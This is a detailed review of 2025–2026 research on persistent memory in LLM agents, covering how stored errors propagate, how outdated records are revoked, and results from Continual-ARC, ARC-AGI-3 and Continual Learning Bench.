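An older experiment helps explain why agents follow stored solutions so readily. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this *experience-following*. They studied one agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that classifies network attacks. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than current ones. For the agent that writes code, they used a program that detects plagiarised code to measure how similar two outputs were.

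Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so the correlation does not by itself prove copying. Xiong and colleagues also ran a more direct test on the driving agent, letting it retrieve the same past cases but replacing the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once. When the agent stored all its own outputs, the gap between the two versions widened over time, as one would expect if each copied error became an example for later tasks.

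The researchers then varied what the agents could store and delete. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. The table shows each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Rule for the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the starting examples, add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add every attempt | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
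| Add attempts that a model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| The same, and delete records with poor results | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Add attempts that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| The same, and delete records with poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| The same, and also delete rarely used records | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

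Agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored none, though the difference was negligible on network attacks. Storing attempts selectively helped most when the check used the known answer. Another method deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks it was used for had gone badly on average. This raised success for all three agents when the results were judged against the known answer. When a model judged the results, deletion lowered the network agent's success by more than 7 points, because the model sometimes removed useful examples.

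An agent in use seldom has the correct answer to check its work against. Coding is a partial exception, since tests can show whether a fix worked before the harness stores it. The full trajectories in *MemDev-Bench* include both failed and successful attempts, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether removing the failed ones would reduce Harm. Removing failed attempts would not prevent every error of the kind they found, because the xarray lesson came from a successful repair and misleads the agent only when applied elsewhere.

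### Keeping the record and discarding the rule

An error can also remain in memory after the record that introduced it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called *error reproduction*. A mistaken rule in memory leads the agent into a bad action, and the harness stores the trajectory of that attempt. A model later draws a new rule from the trajectory, and the new rule contains the same mistake. Deleting the first rule does not remove the trajectory or any rules that came from it.

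Their remedy, *anti-persistence*, is to store only the task, the trajectory and the outcome. For a new task, the agent retrieves trajectories of similar tasks, usually up to five. It can read them as they are, or a model can turn them into guidance that the harness discards after the task. *Imitation* guidance describes patterns of action in successful attempts, and *strategic* guidance sets out their subgoals and overall plan. *Corrective* guidance lists mistakes to avoid, taken from failures. In the paper's constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg, and three failures on similar tasks yield warnings against heating an object before picking it up, putting it on the table before heating it, and searching the cupboards for a microwave that is already in view.

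The harness chooses among these four options by giving each a score:

score = r + c√(log N / n)

Here r is the option's average result on similar past tasks, weighted toward the closest and most recent ones, minus 0.05 for any extra model call. N is the number of similar tasks consulted, n is the number of those that used the option, and c is 0.5. The second term favours options with few results so far, so that the harness does not settle on an option too early.

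Wang and colleagues tested this in AlfWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Three open models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted unseen tasks with their memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment, the agents solved 40.6% of the unseen tasks without memory, 49.0% with stored rules, 49.3% with rules and trajectories, 53.5% with trajectories alone and 59.9% with anti-persistence. The paper's title overstates its result, since every memory design beat no memory on average. One exception to that average was Llama-4-Scout in ScienceWorld, which solved 7.2% of the tasks with both rules and trajectories, against 9.4% without memory.

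A narrower comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of keeping rules. Both versions generated guidance for the current task, but one discarded it afterwards (anti-persistence) and the other stored it for reuse. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success from 26.7% to 54.7% on AlfWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, gained 3.3 and 6.7 points. Anti-persistence averaged 9.3 model calls per test task, about the same as trajectory memory's 9.5 (both calculated from the paper's figures). However, a low call count can make a bad design look efficient. Llama-4-Scout with both rules and trajectories made only 1.15 calls per ScienceWorld task, probably because it gave up early.

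These results show that stored rules can do harm, but not that errors in old rules lead to errors in new ones. To look for this, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of six settings, rules drawn from trajectories exposed to a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern even if no error passed from one rule to the next.

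Their only test with a code-writing agent measured the immediate effect of rules, supplied as skills. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% without skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The loss from wrong skills is about one task, so this test is stronger evidence that correct skills help than that wrong ones hurt. In *MemDev-Bench*, agents given full trajectories solved no more tasks than those using the five systems did on average, so the advantage of raw records may not extend to large repositories.

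### Facts that change after storage

A record that was accurate when the agent stored it can be wrong by the time the agent retrieves it. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with tasks in which the correct tool changed over time, with nothing in the task to reveal the change. Each of the 50 runs had 160 tasks in four phases, one of which fully reversed which tool was correct.

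| Memory during the reversal | Simulated tools | Real file operations |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Append-only (keeps every record in use) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Last write wins (newest success replaces the old record) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Clear the memory after a detected failure | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Revoke records that new evidence contradicts | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Append-only memory performed well while the old tool was still correct, and did worse than no memory only during the reversal. Replacing old records with newer ones did not help, because this version stored only successes and an agent that keeps choosing the old tool rarely has a new success to store.

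Revocation worked best. The harness files each record under a key, such as the type of task and input, and counts the later results that support it (s) or contradict it (f). It estimates the probability that a record is still valid as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and revokes the record if this falls below 0.3 after at least five results. That rule alone would be slow, because a record with ten supporting results would need 25 contradicting ones to be revoked. The harness also revokes a record if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once at least three results are available. Revoked records move to an archive, and the agent no longer retrieves them in normal use. The remaining 5% of failures occurred mostly just after the reversal, before enough contradicting results had accumulated.

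A fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools in these tests, so the gap between 21% and 31% shows how outdated records can do harm, but not how often a real agent would follow them. According to Zhou and colleagues, memory is worse than no memory if ξη > b, where ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated record, η is the probability that it then follows the record, and b is the benefit of the records that are still correct. If an outdated record appears in 60% of prompts and the agent follows it half the time, the correct records must add more than 30 points for memory to help. A model that checks old advice against current evidence has a lower η, so outdated records do less harm.

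Simpler remedies can be enough when someone states the new fact outright. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered a set of questions about facts updated this way, last write wins and revocation both scored 89.0%, while append-only memory scored 58.3%. On questions that require combining several facts, however, revocation scored 4%, below append-only memory's 8%. On a simulated stream of changing user preferences, a version of revocation that tested new records before using them only matched the overall success of an agent without memory.

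Tests with language models find smaller effects. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), a model answered 90.7% of questions correctly when its memory held both a corrected fact and a conclusion drawn from the earlier version. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so the extra text was not the problem. Correcting a fact is therefore not enough if conclusions drawn from the old version stay in memory, just as deleting a mistaken rule does not remove what was derived from it. Better retrieval would not remove the problem either. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash always received the evidence it needed but still failed 36 of 306 questions. Two other models judged that 16 of those failures came from using an outdated state.

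Designers disagree on whether to overwrite an old fact or keep it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tentatively recommends overwriting facts that are often revised, because agents that retrieve both values sometimes pick the old one. But overwriting destroys the history. In *PACMI* (2026), a system whose model rewrote memories in place scored only 42% on questions about earlier states. Edits can also damage facts that have not changed. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system that asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts closest to each new one. The model deleted facts about other people and things, and for 13.3% of facts the system's results included no version. An archive like Zhou and colleagues' preserves the history, but the system must still identify correctly which records conflict. When they gave it wrong keys 20% of the time, its success during the reversal fell from 95.0%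 to 77.7%.

All these corrections, whether immediate or made in an offline review, need something to reveal the change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that most memory systems update only when a new observation reaches them. If a colleague changes a project's configuration while the agent is idle, the old note matches the agent's next search as well as it did before. Revocation relies on failures to detect such changes, so after each one the agent has to fail a few times before it stops using the note.

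## Continual-ARC: puzzles that return after a gap

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) is a benchmark that uses puzzles to test agents on the same kind of job when it comes back later with different details. Much ordinary work is like this. It falls between retrying a bug, where a fix that worked before would still work, and moving to a new issue in the same project, where perhaps nothing from the old issues applies.

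The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each *task* is an unstated rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. For example, one rule enlarges every cell into a block, and another draws diagonal lines from each coloured cell. An *instance* of a task is one input grid, and the agent must produce the matching output grid.

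### Paying for feedback

The main version of the benchmark is a stream of 200 instances, eight from each of 25 tasks. A task's rule stays the same, but a program generates a new input grid for each instance, so an old answer never fits. About four tasks are active at a time. The agent sees a task a few times, then other tasks replace it, and later it returns. The median gap before a return is 5 instances, and the longest is 141.

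Each instance goes as follows:

1. The harness opens a new conversation, which contains nothing from earlier ones except what the harness has stored. The agent sees the task's identifier and the input grid, but no example of the rule.
2. The agent can request a *demonstration*, which is another input grid with its correct output. Each one costs one unit, and the agent can have up to eight.
3. The agent can submit an answer, and it learns only whether the answer is right. Each wrong answer costs one unit, and the eighth ends the instance.
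4. An agent that solves the instance pays for the wrong answers and demonstrations it used. An agent that fails pays all sixteen units, however few demonstrations it requested.
5. The agent sees the final verdict and can then save whatever it likes before the conversation closes.

With w wrong answers and d demonstrations, the charge c for one instance is

c = w + d if the agent solves it, or c = 16 if it fails

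The *budget used*, U, is the average of 100 × c/16 over all instances, where c is the charge for an instance. In the paper's example, the agent solves one instance at a charge of 4, which is 25% of the budget, and fails another, which counts as 100%. U is therefore 62.5%, and the agent has solved 50% of the instances.

U mostly reflects how good the model already was at such puzzles. To measure learning, Lenton and colleagues also run a reset baseline through the same stream. The *share learned* is

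L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − Uₚ)

Here U₀ is the budget this reset baseline uses. Uₚ is what an agent with perfect memory would use, which is the same as the baseline on the first visit to each task and nothing on later visits. If the reset baseline uses 40% of its budget, perfect memory would use 10%, and the agent with memory uses 31%, then memory has saved 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so L = 9/30 = 0.3. L is 0 if memory makes no difference and negative if the agent uses more of its budget than the baseline.

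After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests of 100 instances each. One has four new instances of each familiar task. The other has 100 tasks that never appeared in the stream. On each test, the *share saved* is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

A saving on familiar tasks means the agent has remembered something useful about them, while a saving on unseen tasks means it has become better at such puzzles in general. S is hard to interpret without the budgets, because a drop from 2% to 1% gives 0.5 and a drop from 100% to 90% gives only 0.1.

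### Savings on familiar tasks

Lenton and colleagues tested three publicly available harnesses with persistent memory: prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw. They ran GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive commercial model, in all three. They ran two open models, GLM-5.3 Flash and the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, in prime-agent only.

The harnesses were tested under three sets of instructions. In the first, the harness's default, the agent was told that tasks would return with new inputs, but not what to save. In the second, it was asked after every verdict to save liberally anything that might help later. In the third, which the paper calls expert guidance, the agent had to write a Python program for each task's rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it for that task and run it when the task returned.

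The table compares these with a much simpler memory, the *demonstration cache*. The model runs without a harness or coding tools. The cache keeps every demonstration the model has paid for and shows them again for free when the task returns, but the model still has to work out the rule each time.

| Share saved on familiar tasks (95% interval) | As shipped | Asked to save liberally | One checked program per task | Demonstration cache, no harness |
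|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.04) | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.55) | 0.72 (0.63 to 0.82) | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.67) |
| GPT-6 Luna, hermes-agent | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.10) | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.39) | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.81) | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.67) |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenClaw | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.03) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.64 (0.44 to 0.82) | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.67) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, prime-agent | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) |
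| Qwen3.5-9B, prime-agent | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) |

When agents weren't asked to save to memory liberally, the harnesses showed little or no savings. The exception was prime-agent with GLM-5.3 Flash, though it took three complete runs to show this. Savings were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.37 in the separate runs, and 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) for the three together. Asking the agent to save liberally clearly helped GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent. With GLM, it gave about the same savings as the three runs without the request.

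Telling the agent exactly what to store raised the saving to between 0.62 and 0.74 for GLM and GPT-6 Luna. The baseline is an agent with the same guidance but a wiped memory, so the saving comes from what the agent kept rather than from better play within one instance. Results on the stream itself were similar. With GLM, L was 0.12 (−0.16 to 0.36) as shipped, 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) with the demonstration cache and 0.62 (0.49 to 0.75) with the guidance.

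Qwen did not improve even with the guidance. It had trouble operating the harness, and about half to two thirds of its instances on the stream ended because it repeatedly failed to output an action the harness could read.

The demonstration cache saved a larger share than any harness as shipped, but it had more to save, so the larger saving does not mean it performed better. On familiar tasks, GLM used 39.0% of its budget alone and 21.7% with the cache. Prime-agent lets the model test a rule in code before it answers, so GLM used only 21.8% there even with a wiped memory, and 19.2% with the harness as shipped.

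Storing programs did not require an agent harness either. Lenton and colleagues wrote a fixed procedure that prompts the model for a program, stores it only if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it automatically when the task returns. With GLM, this procedure saved 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) and used 3.7% of the budget, compared with 4.6% for the guided harness.

Because of the guidance, the agent didn't have to decide what would be worth keeping, which was the hardest part of its job. The researchers already knew that each rule can be written as a program and checked against demonstrations. An agent doing unfamiliar work would have to discover something like this for itself, and for many jobs no program handles every later case.

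The length of the gap made little difference. Prime-agent with GLM saved 0.26 when all eight instances of a task came in a row and 0.38 when the researchers shuffled the whole stream. Stored notes don't fade with time, so the poor results must have come from what the harnesses stored or how they retrieved it.

### Where each harness lost the information

Lenton and colleagues read the harnesses' stores and logs to find out. With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent failed at storage. Its instructions explained that notes last only for the current session unless the agent marks them as global. But in 600 sessions across three levels of reasoning effort, the unmodified agent never saved a global note, so it found an empty store on every return. The test setup may be part of the cause, because some of prime-agent's built-in tools failed to load, including one that reviews a session and updates the store.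 Repeating runs with working tools made no significant difference for GLM or Qwen, but the researchers don't report repeating them for GPT-6 Luna.

With GLM, prime-agent failed at retrieval. GLM saved a rule in words for each of the 25 tasks, but the harness listed at most six notes at the start of an instance, and it chose them before it had any information about which task was coming. The store already held a note on the task on 154 returns, but the harness listed that note on only 40 of them. On those 40, the agent bought 0.88 demonstrations on average, used 10.6% of its budget and solved every instance. On the other 114, it bought 2.11 demonstrations and used 23.7%, close to the 24.7% that the agent with a wiped memory used on its returns. The listed rules probably helped, although the 40 returns may also have involved easier tasks. The agent could have searched the store itself, but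 it searched or read it on only 43 of the 154 returns.

OpenClaw's offline review is meant to move useful notes into a file that every later session reads. A note qualifies only after the agent's own searches have found it three times, with three different queries. The agent rarely searched, so no note ever qualified. At low effort, most of its few searches failed because of how the researchers had configured the harness, but OpenClaw still promoted nothing in short repeat runs with working search. When asked to save liberally, the agent wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run, yet it opened a note named for the current task on only one of 329 logged returns. When the expert guidance told it which file to look in, it did so on most returns.

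Hermes-agent stored skill files successfully and loaded at least one on nearly every return. Most of the files held general advice on how to approach a puzzle, which did not measurably reduce the cost. The files did change how the agent worked. At low reasoning effort, it ran code 2.7 times per instance with memory and 15.4 times without.

### When a note on the same task came back

At low effort, hermes-agent also kept files about particular tasks. On 46 of the 175 returns, the agent retrieved something that named the current task. It solved 52% of these and used 72.7% of its budget, compared with 81% and 37.8% on the other 129. Foma's *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a commentary written by an AI agent, takes this to mean that task-specific memory made the agent use more of its budget on returns.

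Task difficulty is at least as likely an explanation. The automatic review in hermes-agent writes notes only after the agent has used its tools at least ten times. An agent tends to use its tools more when it is stuck, so the notes are probably mostly about hard tasks. Those tasks would have been expensive when they returned, with or without a note.

The totals also suggest that the notes caused only part of the gap. Overall, the agent used 45.7% of its budget with memory and 43.8% without it. If the task-specific notes accounted for that entire difference, they added an average of about 8 points to the 46 returns (1.9 × 200 / 46), compared with a 35-point gap between those returns and the others. The estimate is rough because the 1.9 points are within the noise and memory may have helped on other instances. A better test would compare budget use on the same 46 instances with memory kept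 and with it wiped. Lenton and colleagues do not report that comparison and claim only that the notes did not reduce budget use on those returns.

### Notes compared with training the weights

Continual-ARC scores any kind of learning on the same scale, so the researchers also used it to compare stored notes with changes to the model's weights, with GLM as a teacher for Qwen. In some runs, Qwen worked through the stream in prime-agent while GLM wrote what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached. Between instances, the researchers trained Qwen to imitate GLM's replies, a method called DAgger. In other runs, GLM played the stream itself and left its notes and programs for Qwen to use.

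| What Qwen received from GLM | Share saved on familiar tasks | Share saved on unseen tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notes, with no guidance for either model | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.14) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) |
| Stored programs, with guidance for both models | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.10 to 0.00) |
| The same, with all 71 saved files in every prompt | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Training on GLM's replies | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

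In the third row, Qwen did not have to retrieve its notes, but its prompt was about 89,000 tokens longer. It then did about as well on familiar tasks as it did after training, so its notes contained what it needed for those tasks. When Qwen had to find the programs itself, it sometimes opened one that worked and still failed the task. In the final 50 instances of the stream, it opened the program for the current task 30 times. In 27 of those cases the program would have produced the right answer, but Qwen solved only 17.

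On unseen tasks, only the training clearly helped. A program for one puzzle doesn't solve another, but the puzzles share many operations, such as filling cells or shifting objects, so an agent could store and recombine these. When the researchers told GLM to keep a library of reusable functions, it wrote 75, but only one was used in two programs. When they gave it the functions that make up the familiar tasks' rules, it used them in fewer than a tenth of instances and saved nothing on unseen tasks (−0.06, interval −0.17 to 0.04). The one steady gain from notes on unseen tasks came from GLM in prime-agent as shipped, which saved 0.08 (interval 0.03 to 0.12) after the researchers combined three runs with many repeats of the test.

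Part of what Qwen learned from training was how to operate the harness. Before training, it solved about 18 of the 100 unseen tasks in prime-agent and 31 without a harness. After training, it solved 47 to 52. There is still a gain when the baseline is Qwen without a harness, but the share saved on unseen tasks falls from 0.29 to roughly 0.17 (calculated from the budgets the paper reports). Giving untrained Qwen the advice its teacher had read raised its score only to 22–33 tasks.

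Training on one stream took 263 GPU-hours and about $1,250, and it needed a stronger model, GLM, whose reasoning the researchers could copy. They also tried training Qwen on its own successes and using another method of learning from GLM's moves, but neither worked reliably. The trained Qwen remained far behind GLM on unseen tasks, using 60.4% of the budget compared with about 23% for GLM, which had no training on the stream.

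### Stronger models and harder puzzles

Most of these results come from small models on ARC-AGI-1, the easiest of the benchmark's three tracks, and stronger models may be better at judging what to keep. The main comparisons use a single stream of 25 tasks. Every agent saw the task's identifier, which makes the right note easier to find than in most real work. Lenton's employer, Unify, builds agent systems, but it does not build any of the three harnesses tested. The researchers have released the records of their runs.

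A smaller experiment used a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the harder grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at what was in effect low reasoning effort. On familiar tasks, prime-agent's saving was −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) as shipped and 0.66 (0.49 to 0.82) with the guidance. Neither version saved anything measurable on unseen tasks.

The tasks on ARC-AGI-3 are small games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. Each time a game returns, the agent plays a new level with the same rules. Prime-agent solved 65.8% of the levels both with its memory and with its memory wiped, while the model without a harness solved 25.8%. The harness greatly improved performance, but the experiment detected no effect from its memory.

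### Near-perfect scores on public ARC-AGI-3 games

Other developers have built systems that score about 100% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and many of these systems keep notes or programs. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level in no more actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100.0%, Retrodict at 99.9% and baseline1 at 99.0%. Baseline1 writes a program that models the game's rules, checks it and plans with it, and Tycho can do the same. Retrodict logs every frame and accepts a proposed rule only if it explains the recorded history.

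These scores are compatible with Continual-ARC, because the systems differ from a plain model in much more than memory. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an agent that combines persistent memory, coding tools and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. Without a test of the same agent with only the memory removed, we can't tell how much the memory contributed. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the agent also writes a program for each game's rules. They reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the higher score, so their result partly reflects extra attempts and a better model.

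Memory is also not enough for a high score. On the same leaderboard, a version of OpenClaw with memory and code execution scored 5.2%, and TELL, an agent that collects confirmed knowledge in a memory file, scored 43.9%. In *Continual Harness*, Karten compared two harnesses. Both used the same model and kept memory and skills, but one scored 20.54% and the other 8.25%.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) comes closer to a test of memory. As GPT-5.6 played, it wrote a manual for each game with the mechanics and hazards it had found. It scored 96.15 on its first run, and 100, 94.81 and 100 on three later runs that started with its manuals. The manuals could add at most 3.85 points to the first score, and one of the three later runs scored lower than the first. Weaker models had more to gain. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 without GPT-5.6's manuals, and 88.78 and 96.42 in two runs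 with them.

The effect is large, and the notes are very likely responsible for most of it. But Gemini played the same levels that GPT-5.6 had played when it wrote the manuals, so a note could reveal where a hazard is on a particular level. Bedi argues that the manuals do not simply store solutions, because Gemini still got stuck on the game with the most documentation, but one difficult game is weak evidence about the notes on the other 24. Continual-ARC avoids the problem of repeated levels by generating new ones, and in that test prime-agent's memory had no measurable effect on familiar games.

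Developers can also adapt a whole system to the public games, so ARC Prize does not consider public scores a valid measure of progress, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported an early example in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Some of the largest gains came from information that lasts only for one game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted old parts of the conversation instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on non-public games. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose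 to keep, and 98.6% with retained reasoning and compaction.

GPT-6 Astra reached that score without any notes from earlier attempts at the same games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with the same kind of harness. Persistent memory can therefore add almost nothing to the scores of models this strong on these games. Smaller models can still improve, but their results are no easier to attribute to a particular cause. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 competition entry that stores confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many choices in design, inference and training rather than to any single component.

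## Note-keeping by frontier models in professional tasks and games

Most of the Continual-ARC results came from small models solving abstract puzzles. *Continual Learning Bench*, which researchers at UC Berkeley, Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison published in June 2026, tested stronger models on tasks closer to paid work, such as querying a database or forecasting sales.

The benchmark has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems, or *instances*. The instances in a task share a hidden structure that an agent can work out from experience but could not have learned in training. Experts in each field checked that the tasks resembled real work and that lessons from early instances would help with later ones.

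| Task | Instances | What an agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Layout and units of an unfamiliar database | Correct answers with few queries |
| Bug fixes | 19 | Layout and test commands of two Python projects | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | An accurate map of occupied frequencies |
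| Poker | 120 | Fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and price effects across three shops | Accurate five-year forecasts |
| Patient survival | 20 | Traits that predict survival across five studies | Better estimates than a study's overall average |

In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews. The researchers made the database awkward on purpose. They abbreviated the column names, stored prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods, and added columns that look useful but aren't. For each question the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries, and its score is

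score = 1 − q/15 if the answer is correct, or 0 if it is wrong

where q is the number of queries. Suppose the question is how many electronics purchases were verified. An agent that already knows the right table (g2_reviews) and column (vrf) needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that has to find them again might need three and score 0.80. After question 20, the researchers change the database. They rename one table, split a date column and add a new price column beside the old one, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

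To separate learning from ability, the researchers also run each system with a reset baseline. The *gain* is

gain = (r − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r is the system's average score, r₀ is its average when it starts every instance afresh, and r_max is the highest possible score. If memory raises the average from 0.6 to 0.7 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%. Continual-ARC divides by what perfect memory would save, whereas this formula divides by the distance to a perfect score. A perfect score on the database means answering every question without a single query, so even flawless notes would fall short of 100%.

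The benchmark also reports a *reward*, which uses the same formula but replaces r₀ with GPT-5.4's score without memory. Reward therefore measures a system's overall performance, while gain measures how much of that performance comes from experience.

### Keeping the whole history

The simplest system keeps the entire conversation, including all earlier instances, in the context window. This isn't memory by Anthropic's definition, because it is one long session. Three other systems condense this history. With the notepad, the model updates its own notes at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracts and retrieves short memories, and ACE revises a playbook after each instance. The coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex keep one conversation and compact it as it grows.

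The table shows the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard as of 25 November 2026. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

| What carries over | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30.43 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18.39 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $38.60 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | $49.62 |
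| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18.34 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $31.53 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14.28 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.5% | $7.60 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $62.75 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27.21 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13.32 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15.23 |

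The researchers conclude that keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. The top of the table supports them, but comparisons within one model are less one-sided. With Sonnet 4.6, the full history beat the notepad on both measures. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad won on both. With GPT-5.4, the full history easily beat ACE, which cost more than three times as much, but Mem0 had the higher gain at the same cost. Mem0 still ended with a lower reward because its reset baseline was worse, which left it more to recover. The June paper gives 95% intervals, and there the gains were 20.2% ± 5.9 for Mem0 and 20.1% ± 9.1 for the full history, so the experiment can't separate the two. (Several scores changed between June and November. Opus 4.7's reward, for example, went from 10.2% to 18.3%.)

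Where agents with the full history did better, the researchers attributed this to information the other systems lost or distorted. Memory modules drew false general rules from a few instances and kept outdated information. An agent with the full history can check the exact query it ran and the result. Wang and colleagues likewise found that raw trajectories worked better than stored rules in simulated households and shops.

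Agents given the history relied too much on recent instances. The researchers split each system's gain into the gain on the first instance after a change in the environment, when only older lessons can help, and the gain on later instances, when the agent has feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the largest gain on the first instance after a change but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with the full history gained almost nothing on that first instance but adapted well later.

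The gains also varied by task. On the database task, Sonnet 4.6 with the full history improved mainly because it stopped scoring zero on questions it often failed without the history. It learned almost nothing on the patient survival task, where agents get no score between instances and patterns specific to one study seem to have misled them.

These sequences are short enough that most of the history fits in a context window, which wouldn't be true of a year's work. The leaderboard also has no model newer than those in the June paper. Anthropic's experiments cover some of that gap.

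### What newer Claude models write down

In November 2026, Anthropic published experiments on its models' memory, including the database task. Each question started a new session, and only a directory of notes carried over. After answering, Claude was given the correct answer and could write a note for later.

Good notes here come from a loop. The agent gets a question wrong, records the failure, guesses at the cause, tests the guess and writes down a rule for future questions. According to 机器之心, the models differed in how far round this loop they got:

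- Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses.
- Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
- Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading, and wrote a correction when it had been wrong.
- Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop. Most of its entries gave a rule, how it knew the rule was right, the answers to earlier questions and warnings about traps.

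Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed it. Park's (2026) Korean summary of the experiments, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, gives average scores for the three newest models. The last column is calculated with the benchmark's gain formula.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Difference | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 60% |
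| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

The benchmark scores a wrong answer as 15 queries. On that scoring, Opus 5.5 went from 5.2 queries per question to 2.4. The practical minimum is about one.

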